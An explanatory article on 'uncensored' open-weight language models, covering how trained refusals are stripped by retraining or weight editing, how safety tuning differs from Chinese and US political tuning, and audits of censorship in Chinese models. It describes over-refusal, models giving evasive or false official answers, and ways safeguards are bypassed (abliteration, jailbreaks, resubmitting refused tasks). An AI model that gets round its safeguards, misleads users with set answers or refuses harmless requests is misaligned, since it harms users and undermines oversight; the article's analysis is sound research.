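# Removing refusals and political tuning from open-weight language models: the arguments on misuse and access to information

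## Open weights, trained refusals and what "uncensored" means

An open-weight language model is one whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download, run and alter, and which its developer cannot recall. Most are trained to refuse some requests, but users can remove these trained refusals by altering the weights on their own machines, and have done so since 2023. A model altered so that it seldom or never refuses is usually called "uncensored". Critics argue that the practice lowers the barrier to weapons, cybercrime and terrorism, while defenders argue that it restores access to information that a company or government chose to withhold.

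### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units connected in layers. Each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. During training, the model makes predictions, usually of the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve later predictions. Nobody writes facts or rules into the weights by hand. The finished model uses these weights for everything it does, including declining requests.

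Training has two main stages, pre-training and post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, developers begin pre-training by feeding the model billions or trillions of examples, a process that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but only continues the text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or have people rate its outputs and reward the kind that raters prefer. Post-training takes far less computing power but a good deal of human labour.

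Refusals mostly come from post-training. The part called safety tuning teaches a model to decline requests its developer judges likely to cause harm. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an earlier update in the same series, describes one common method, in which developers write attacks on their own model and then train it to refuse them. Political tuning uses similar tools to make a model avoid subjects sensitive to a government, party or ideology, or answer questions about them with a set line. The two can look identical to a user, since either may produce the same polite refusal.

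In both cases the model generalises from examples, and it can generalise badly. Bengio and colleagues note how hard it is to specify the wanted behaviour precisely enough to hold across the huge range of real uses. One result is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

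People who download a model usually cannot look up what its developer tuned it for. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" models from "open-source" ones, which disclose more, and notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. The software foundation Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders therefore mostly have to find out what a model was trained not to say by asking it questions.

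### Where a limit can sit, and what survives a download

A developer who wants to keep a model from giving out certain information can change its training data, its weights, or the service around it.

Limits on the service are called system-level safeguards. These are filters, monitors and account checks that a provider runs around a model, and they do not travel with downloaded weights. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that wraps models such as GPT-5 in a chat window, web access and content filters. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all depend on controlling access to the model, and that no one can apply them universally once the weights are public. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights,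 but anyone running the model can trivially switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company may still be subject to that company's safety and political filters, but people who run it at home are not.

Tuning, by contrast, comes with the downloaded weights, so a fresh copy refuses just as its developer trained it to. But the new owner can change those weights and remove the refusals at low cost. "Abliteration" is the common name for doing this by editing the weights directly instead of retraining the model. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights. Casper and colleagues go further, arguing that enough additional training can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make removing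 them onerous.

Developers can also remove a subject from the training data before pre-training. Every copy of the model then has the same gap in its knowledge, which a user cannot switch off. To fill it, someone has to teach the model the missing material. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has substantially reduced what models know about topics relevant to biological weapons. But one attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, was ineffective, and filtering seems to last when it covers a whole scientific field and to fail for narrow topics or simple tendencies such as rudeness. It may not suit hacking at all, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer may also discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

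All of this matters more because release is permanent. Casper and colleagues contrast two cases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had passed three million downloads a month. Some users want this permanence. AISI says the benefits of open weights include being able to run models privately, without sending data to a provider, and to build on a base that no provider can change or withdraw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open models distribute power and make safety research easier. It would be hard to keep these advantages while giving developers a way to recall a model.

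### What a model can do and what it will do

People who study misuse distinguish between a model's capability and its disposition. Capability is what the model can do, and disposition is how readily it answers requests it could refuse.

Safety tuning mostly changes how a model tends to respond rather than what it knows. Bengio and colleagues treat it as something developers turn to when a model already has potentially dangerous knowledge, as distinct from keeping that knowledge out in the first place. This is largely because of the order of training. Models pick up most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that this knowledge is difficult to remove or substantially change later. A model that declines a chemistry question was probably trained on much the same chemistry as a model that answers it. Removing the refusal therefore takes much less work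 than building the capability did, because the person who does it starts with a model that has already been through an enormous training run and has to undo only a small amount of later training.

In AISI's testing, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking exercises, mainly those that involved taking a program apart to see how it works. The testers got past these refusals by giving the model the same task a few more times, so the refusals were a poor guide to what it could do.

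Post-training also teaches skills, however, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits it with a growing share of recent gains in ability. Removing refusals does not add knowledge either. An uncensored model that never learned a subject may make up an answer, which is of little help to a poisoner or a historian. It is harder to predict whether a politically tuned model knows more than it says, and only testing can settle that. A model that goes silent about a massacre may well have the facts, while one that has seen the official account many thousands of times might have little else to offer.

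A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an unaltered model to answer what its developer trained it to refuse. Like removing refusals from the weights, it exposes capability that tuning has suppressed, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user meets the same refusals. The developer of a closed model can study the prompt, patch the weakness and ban the account. An open-weight model altered to remove refusals answers ordinary prompts, and its users have no account for the developer to ban.

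The safeguards on closed models can still be bypassed. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers given ten tries got past them about half the time. This affects how to estimate the harm from uncensored models, and two terms are useful for doing so. Uplift is how much more a model helps a person towards a goal than the other means they have, such as a search engine, a library or a knowledgeable friend. Marginal risk is the harm that a release or an alteration adds beyond what would have happened without it. An uncensored model might give a novice a lot of uplift over a library but add little marginal risk if an equally able uncensored model was already available. A weakness of this reasoning is that a long run of releases, each adding only a little risk to the one before, can add a lot in total.

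### How far open models trail closed ones

If removing a model's refusals exposes its underlying capabilities, then it matters how capable open-weight models are. At the start of December 2026, the best of them were roughly three months behind the best closed models in general ability.

That figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026). On 3 December, Raschka used an index that scores old and new models on one scale to find, for each open-weight model, the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The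 gap widens daily until the next open release narrows it. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and had grown to 93 days by 3 December.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags.

| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | about 3 months |
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
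| Length of task completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Hacking ability (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking ability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares its four-month gap to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, gives Epoch's later hacking figure, which is based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI had measured a hacking gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has shrunk on its tests.

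The true gap may be wider. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of public and private tests, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn three months into nearly six. Its data are imperfect, and it also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because outside hosting companies sometimes run open models badly, which lowers their scores.

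The largest open-weight models also need far more hardware than most people own. This delays home use of models with frontier ability but doesn't prevent it. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that models that fit on a consumer graphics card take a year or less to match frontier models.

Even by the longer estimates, an ability that first appears behind a provider's filters and account checks is available within months in an open-weight model that has neither. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

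### Two movements under one word

Two separate movements brought the word "uncensored" into this field. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture on the history of open models, starts its timeline with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, followed that year by Llama 2 and the French Mistral 7B. Hobbyists soon began to produce versions without refusals, and in May 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford published an essay defending the practice. They thought the models' developers were too cautious or did not share their values. The second movement began after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model that avoided questions touching the Chinese state or gave official answers to them. Companies objected to this government censorship and set about removing it, and within weeks the American search firm Perplexity had released an altered version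 called R1 1776. Both groups retrained or edited someone else's weights and said they were undoing censorship, though a refusal to help with a bomb and a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square have little in common beyond the training methods behind them. Judging an altered model therefore requires asking what the alteration removed and what effects the removal has.

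## How safety tuning and political tuning differ in purpose

Safety tuning and political tuning can produce refusals that look the same, but developers and governments publish rules on what models should withhold, usually with reasons. US companies mostly write their own rules, while in China the state writes a single list that covers everything from subversion to pornography. Since July 2025 the US government has also set ideological conditions on the language models it buys. It presents these conditions as requirements for neutrality, but critics call them political tuning.

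### What developers' safety rules are meant to prevent

OpenAI and Anthropic publish usage policies for their models, as does Meta for its open-weight Llama family. The core prohibitions are similar, and it is usually clear whom each one protects. Bans on help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons protect the many people such a weapon could kill. Bans on malicious software and fraud protect people whose money or data criminals would take. The ban on sexual material involving children protects children. Rules against encouraging suicide or self-harm protect the user, who may already be in danger.

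Most of this conduct is a crime almost everywhere, and the harm it causes, such as deaths from a nerve agent, does not depend on anyone's politics.

The companies also restrict disinformation, deception of voters, and abuse based on race or religion. The harm in these cases depends on what people come to believe or how they take a remark, and the company has to decide which statements count as harmful. Developers are more open here to the charge that their safety rules reflect a political outlook.

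Meta's policy applies to someone who runs Llama at home only as a condition of the licence. The model's refusals come from its tuning, which can make it refuse more or less than the policy prohibits.

### One Chinese list for subversion and pornography

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". A single clause prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. Other clauses of the article cover discrimination, intellectual property, and people's health, reputation and privacy.

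Two technical documents turn these principles into tests that a company can run. TC260, the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards, released the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in February 2024. Companies were to assess their services against it before registering them with regulators. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard with the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but its introduction ties it to the registration and testing of services that can shape public opinion. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

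Both documents contain the same list of 31 risks. Eight are classed as content that violates socialist core values, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the national image as well as terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as breach of copyright, and seven concern the rights of individuals, including health and privacy. The remaining two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

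The Chinese term *anquan*, which appears in both titles, can mean either safety or security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has translated both documents, concluded in December 2025 that China's standards for generative AI reflect leaders' concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. The list is consistent with that conclusion, but it also includes much that an American company would call ordinary safety.

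The list of 31 risks does not name some of the gravest ordinary dangers. In its general provisions of 2024, TC260 separately told providers to watch for models that could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but the list mentions neither. A provider could test for them under a catch-all entry for content that other laws prohibit, but the list is less explicit about them than about the nation's image.

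Providers test their models with a library of keywords and three banks of questions. The minimum sizes and pass marks are the same in the 2024 and 2025 documents.

| Test material | Minimum size | What it covers | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | The 17 risks under socialist values and discrimination | None; weekly updates |
| Questions that test the content of answers | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 90% of sampled answers free of every risk |
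| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The same 17 risks as the keywords | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects | At most 5% refused |

For the refusal tests, the provider draws at least 300 questions from each bank. If it draws exactly 300 from each, a model passes if it answers no more than 15 of the questions it should refuse and refuses no more than 15 of those it should answer. In 2024 the assessment strictly required these thresholds. SAMR and SAC later moved them to an appendix of reference methods, but kept the 90% mark for safe answers in the main text.

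A model that refused every question about China's political system would fail, because the bank of questions that models should answer includes some on that subject. Its answers should also avoid harming the national image, and both documents ask providers to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception". TC260 also wanted providers to guide models towards "positive" content. The easiest way to meet all these demands is to train a model to give set, approved answers. Researchers have since measured both refusals and set answers in Chinese models, and set answers are harder for users to notice.

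These rules also help explain why the political limits end up in downloaded weights. The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a provider cannot reach it by adding a filter to its website. SAMR and SAC suggest training the model on examples that annotators have labelled for safety, and recommend that the annotators' instructions cover all 31 risks. A developer who follows this advice covers subversion and pornography in the same training. Under the standard, providers should also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers 29 of the 31 risks. A Chinese model may therefore leave some things out because it never learned them.

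The 2023 measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt research and development that does not reach that public. They do not clearly apply to weights that someone downloads in Berlin. But a company that plans to offer the same model to Chinese customers has good reason to tune it before publishing the weights, in which case the user in Berlin gets the tuned model. It is uncertain how closely companies follow the standards, and CSET doubts that they will always do so as they rush to release new models.

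### The American order against "woke" AI

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It covers only the large language models that federal agencies buy, and states that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. Agencies may buy only models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply, the vendor pays to remove the model.

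The order's definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which most people would consider a fault in a reference tool. The definition also includes "concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, which academics study. A vendor could reasonably wonder whether a model may explain those concepts favourably when the evidence supports them.

Supporters argue that companies had politicised the models first. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers because its developer had put diversity above accuracy. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, called this "100% intentional" and alleged that large teams at technology companies write such policies and encode them. If he is right, the order would have the companies undo their own political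 tuning.

The White House budget office, OMB, explained in December 2025 how agencies should apply the principles. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased output. Agencies can also ask for the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as matched pairs of political questions.

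Agencies can also ask whether anyone changed a model to satisfy another government's rules, which would reveal tuning for the Chinese standard. OMB does not require these checks for models obtained free under an open-source licence, though agencies should still assess how well such models fit the principles before using them. The memo's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the reference to DEI.

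The contract language has changed several times since. An early draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, went well beyond neutrality. It proposed that a model "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though the vendor would not have to retrain it or alter its weights. In comments filed in April 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) and other civil-liberties groups objected that safety training itself restricts some lawful uses, so the two halves of the clause contradicted each other. A refusal that comes from the weights is hard to remove without changing them. The draft treated a vendor's safety rules as a private preference that the customer could override, much as people who make uncensored models do.

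In June GSA removed the reference to DEI, as the law firm Venable (2026) noted. The version issued that autumn dropped most of the remaining language on ideology, including the ban on building in partisan judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. But the government may still test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. An American contract, too, now lists safety and ideology together, without specifying which ideological content counts.

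The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon gave contracting staff template language for both principles in a 20 October memo and called compliance with the White House directives mandatory.

Critics regard the policy itself as a form of political tuning. EFF calls it "heavy-handed censorship" that pressures companies to fit their models to the administration's agenda, and the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that "neutral" will mean whatever the administration believes. Brookings, a think tank, describes a largely undefined "ideological filter" that raises free-speech concerns. R Street, a free-market think tank that likes the administration's wider AI plan, also objects, arguing that neutrality is a worthy aim but does not translate into easily enforceable rules.

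The way officials presented the order supports the critics. Axios reported in *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) that Trump said at the signing that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The White House adviser David Sacks credited the conservative activist Chris Rufo with helping to define "woke".

Some evidence also suggests that enforcement is uneven. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy had joined other groups in warning OMB about Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Hickok (2026) recounts in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the groups pointed to Grok's output about a "white genocide" in South Africa and to output that appeared to cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. Agencies continued to expand its use. Hickok is a party to that dispute, but a neutrality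 rule that tolerated such answers while punishing DEI would not be neutral.

Even so, the order is much milder than the Chinese rules. It governs only government purchases, names no subject that a model must refuse, and lets vendors keep an ideological slant if they disclose it. But it singles out one side's ideas as the example of dogma, which gives vendors a reason to tune against those ideas even if no agency asks. Researchers would need to compare models from before and after the order to find out whether vendors have done so. Hickok points out that the public cannot see what special versions companies may have supplied to the government or how those versions performed in tests.

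### Four tests for telling them apart

One useful way to distinguish safety tuning from political tuning is by how the harm would happen. Safety rules are mostly meant to prevent physical injury or crime, such as poisoning or data theft, while political rules are meant to influence what people come to believe about a government, party or cause.

Another test of a refusal's purpose is whether the withheld content is true and publicly available elsewhere. A developer who hides a true and well-documented fact is probably trying to control what people think, because the refusal does little to stop anyone determined to find it. The test is less reliable for technical instructions, which can be accurate, partly public and still dangerous once a model has gathered and explained them.

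Third, refusals differ in whom they protect. Some protect potential victims of an attack, who have a claim to protection whatever their opinions. Others protect the position of a ruling party that wants to avoid embarrassment. The Chinese list protects both individuals and the party, since it covers defamation of private individuals as well as harm to the national image.

Finally, people should be able to read the rule and challenge it. China's 2023 measures and main standard are public. The government completed their companion, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, in April 2025, but CSET's translators could find no public copy of the full final text. Providers also compile their own keyword libraries, so the published rules do not show which names and dates those libraries contain. The central government requires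 companies to accept complaints and lets users report services that break the rules, but a person who thinks a lawful service withholds too much has no comparable right to contest the rule.

The US General Services Administration took two rounds of public comments on its contract clause and changed the wording. Companies also publish their usage policies, but they can rewrite them at will, and a user who disagrees can do little except complain or switch to a competitor.

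Applying the tests to six kinds of request gives some clear results and some awkward ones.

| Request | How harm could happen | True and public elsewhere? | Whom a refusal protects | Published rule, open to challenge? | Purpose of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A protocol for making a pathogen more dangerous | Physical | Partly | The public | Published | Safety |
| The 1989 Tiananmen killings | Through belief, if at all | Yes | The ruling party | Broad category published; little room to challenge | Political |
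| Working malware | Criminal | Partly | Owners of computers | Published | Safety |
| A racial slur quoted in a history lesson | Through insult | Yes | Members of the group | Published in broad terms | Safety, misapplied |
| Election falsehoods | Through belief | False | Voters, or a party | Published, but with disputes over what is false | Depends on the claim |
| A drug dosage | Physical | Usually | The user or someone else | Published in broad terms | Safety, often overcautious |

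Tiananmen is the clearest example of a subject restricted for political reasons. Chinese troops killed protesters and bystanders in Beijing in June 1989, and libraries outside China hold detailed accounts. Knowing about the killings does not help anyone commit a crime. The published standard does not mention them, so a developer has to infer what a model may say about them from phrases about the national image and social stability, or learn it from regulators.

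The tests give conflicting results for the pathogen and the malware. The possible injury is severe and would fall on people outside the conversation. This matters more than the fact that much of the relevant science is true and in print, which on its own would suggest that a refusal is censorship. A developer can also refuse to give the working protocol while still explaining how diseases spread, so the refusal need not hide a whole subject.

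A model tuned for safety may refuse questions about drug doses because a wrong dose can kill. But refusing to tell a parent the normal dose for a feverish child at night protects nobody, since the dose is printed on the packet, and it delays an answer the parent needs quickly. The developer's purpose in both cases is to prevent harm, but it justifies a refusal only when someone asks how much of the drug would kill a person without arousing suspicion.

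The history lesson raises a similar problem, because a teacher who asks what a segregationist politician said needs the exact words, including the slur. A rule against abuse exists to protect the people the slur targets, and reading an accurate quotation in class does not abuse them. A model that refuses has probably learned to react to the word rather than to how it is used, which makes this an over-refusal. Someone who suspects ideology might instead cite the US order, under which suppressing facts about race counts as DEI, but the teacher is left without the quotation under either explanation.

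Election falsehoods are the hardest to classify as a safety or a political matter. A message giving voters the wrong polling day does harm by changing what people believe, but the falsehood is easy to check, and identifiable people may lose their vote. A leaflet claiming that a candidate's tax plan will ruin the country is ordinary campaigning, and a developer who blocks it for one party and not another is taking sides. China's list includes "false and harmful information", and the fairness of such a category depends in practice on who decides what is false.

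### Whether all tuning is political

These tests also rest on values. Treating physical injury as more serious than damage to social order is a liberal choice, and Chinese officials need not share it. They could argue that separatist agitation leads to bloodshed, so silence on some subjects saves lives. American safety rules also reflect the views of the people who write them. A few unelected employees decide how much risk is acceptable, which groups need protection and when an adult may learn something dangerous. Andreessen makes this complaint about technology companies, and the Brennan Center makes a version of it about the White House.

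Removing the tuning would still leave a biased model. Hickok argues that every AI system has bias in its data and design, because a model amplifies the views that appear most often in its training material. On this argument, safety tuning and political tuning are both attempts to impose someone's values on a model that already reflects other people's, and people call the tuning "safety" when they share its values.

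The objection is right that no safety rule is free of values, but rules based on values can still have different purposes. A pharmacist who refuses to sell a lethal quantity of a drug and a censor who cuts a death toll from a newspaper both withhold something because of their values, but they would respond differently to evidence. The pharmacist's refusal depends on a prediction that the sale would make an injury more likely, so showing that the prediction is wrong removes the reason to refuse. The censor may already know that the death toll is accurate, and better evidence for it strengthens the reason to cut it because publication would be more embarrassing.

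A developer who blocks a chemistry answer for safety should be willing to release it if it turns out to give no practical help to a poisoner, whereas a government that blocks discussion of a massacre will not lift the block when historians confirm the details.

Rival countries also agree on some rules and not on others. China's TC260 has warned providers about malware and biological and chemical weapons, which American companies also write rules against, but no American company's safety policy protects the image of the Chinese Communist Party. Agreement between rivals makes it less likely that a rule serves only one of them, though it doesn't prove that the rule is fair, since governments of every kind can share an interest in controlling their citizens.

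This reply handles clear cases, such as separating a pathogen protocol from the history of Tiananmen, but gives little help with a contested claim about a candidate, where people disagree about both the facts and the harm. It also relies on knowing why someone wrote a rule, and official reasons can be incomplete. A ministry may sincerely want a rule to prevent terrorism and also use it against peaceful critics. A company may say a refusal protects users when it mainly fears bad publicity.

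## What politically tuned models withhold and distort

Tests of Chinese language models show that many repeat official positions, leave out facts and refuse political questions more often than other models do. Newer models seem to refuse less and give the official account more. Western models have political slants of their own, partly because they learned from some of the same Chinese state media. There is much less evidence on how any of this affects users.

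### Four behaviours, and what a user can notice

A politically tuned model can keep information from a user in four ways. The DeepSeek-R1 answers described below come from *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), and the example about the internet comes from *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, 2026).

| Behaviour | Example | What a user can notice |
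|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | R1 declines to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square | The refusal, though not always the reason for it |
| Set official line | Asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replies that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times | The tone, and the fact that the reply ignores the question |
| Omission inside a fluent answer | A model describes how China manages the internet and leaves out the Great Firewall | Nothing, unless the user already knows the facts |
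| Facts in the reasoning but not in the answer | A model works through an event and then refuses to discuss it | The mismatch, if the service displays the reasoning |

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on Taiwan's sovereignty, uses coarser categories. It separates "hard" censorship, meaning complete refusal, from "soft" censorship, meaning evasive replies. The "soft" category therefore includes both slogans that most readers would recognise as slogans and smooth paragraphs that leave out a fact.

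There is least evidence for the claim that a model's reasoning contains facts its answer leaves out. Models such as R1 write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some services show these steps to the user. When R1 censored an answer, it usually skipped the reasoning, so missing reasoning was a sign of censorship. Naseh and colleagues found a few cases of reasoning followed by a refusal or a stock answer in six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, but these made up less than 0.3% of the answers, and the reasoning did not always make sense.

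### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally asking each one in 100 separate conversations. Four of the models were Chinese, and the other five were versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama 2. The subjects came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

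When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The highest refusal rate among non-Chinese models was 2.8%, for an uncensored version of Llama 2.

Pan and Xu also counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the main facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed this test, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. BaiChuan refused the most but failed on only 8%, so it ranks below DeepSeek on refusals and above it on accuracy.

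Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question, others avoided its main point, and a few were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. That error could be due to censorship or just missing information. Political tuning can also cause over-refusal. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

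Pan and Xu's questions date from June 2023, according to their supporting information, and three of the four Chinese models are from that year. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and Doubao, alongside American models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, a third set in China, a third in a foreign democracy and a third in an invented place. Within each matched set, only the cities and the name of the government changed. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse requests about China, but they treated foreign and invented places alike.

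The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whether it criticised the government. They refused requests to mobilise people more often even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors and refused some requests that only expressed criticism, although they could distinguish criticism from organising when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests.

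### From refusals to official answers

An audit that counts only refusals would miss most of R1's censorship. Naseh and colleagues collected prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, discarded any that at least one of three Western models flagged as harmful, and kept the roughly 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 gave a set official answer to 97.3% of these and openly refused the other 2.7%.

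Those percentages show the form of R1's censorship, not how common it is, because the researchers kept only prompts that triggered it. To compare subjects, they generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every answer on 66 topics and more than 90% of answers on 86. It censored the least on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that ended in famine, but still censored two thirds of those answers.

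Discarding the harmful prompts first kept ordinary safety refusals from being counted as political censorship. An existing public set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects would have caused that error. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, because many asked for something dangerous in a Chinese setting.

DeepSeek's 2025 update, R1-0528, seems to have relied on set answers even more than the original R1. China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media, found that the original had often explored the group's sensitive questions in long lists of points, while the update evaded them in language that read like statements from party representatives.

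The clearest evidence of a move away from refusals comes from models that read images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, on 200 images from politically charged subjects such as Xinjiang and the Hong Kong protests. They also asked about some of the subjects in text alone. Across 21,708 trials in Chinese and English, an AI judge marked refusals separately from answers that advanced the government's account. Four successive releases of Alibaba's Qwen gave these results:

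| Model | Open refusals | Answers advancing the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The nine models usually replaced the sensitive subject with a harmless one. For example, an answer might describe a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade", or a detention facility as a vocational training centre. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73% of open refusals but under 5% of the answers that advanced the official account. Someone relying on that search would have concluded that Qwen was becoming less restricted.

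The four releases are small models that differ in size and design as well as in tuning, so the trend may not hold for Alibaba's largest models. Three experts who checked 200 answers agreed much less about official framing than about refusals. The AI judge missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, which suggests that the percentages are too low. The audit does not cover facts in a model's reasoning, because Yang and colleagues switched reasoning off in the two models that had it.

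Simple omission is even harder to interpret, because about 85% of all the answers left out an expected fact or got one wrong, and the non-Chinese models did so slightly more often than the Chinese ones. Answers that favoured the official account stood out because they more often replaced the fact with something false or euphemistic. Such replacements made up 57% of their failures, compared with 13% for other answers.

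### The language of the question

Yang and colleagues also found that the same models gave the official account in 16% of answers to Chinese prompts and 6% of answers to English ones. Every model did so more often in Chinese, including the two from outside China.

The US government has measured a similar difference. In September, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reported that DeepSeek's models had repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the test, which used 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in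 5% of cases in English and 12% in Chinese.

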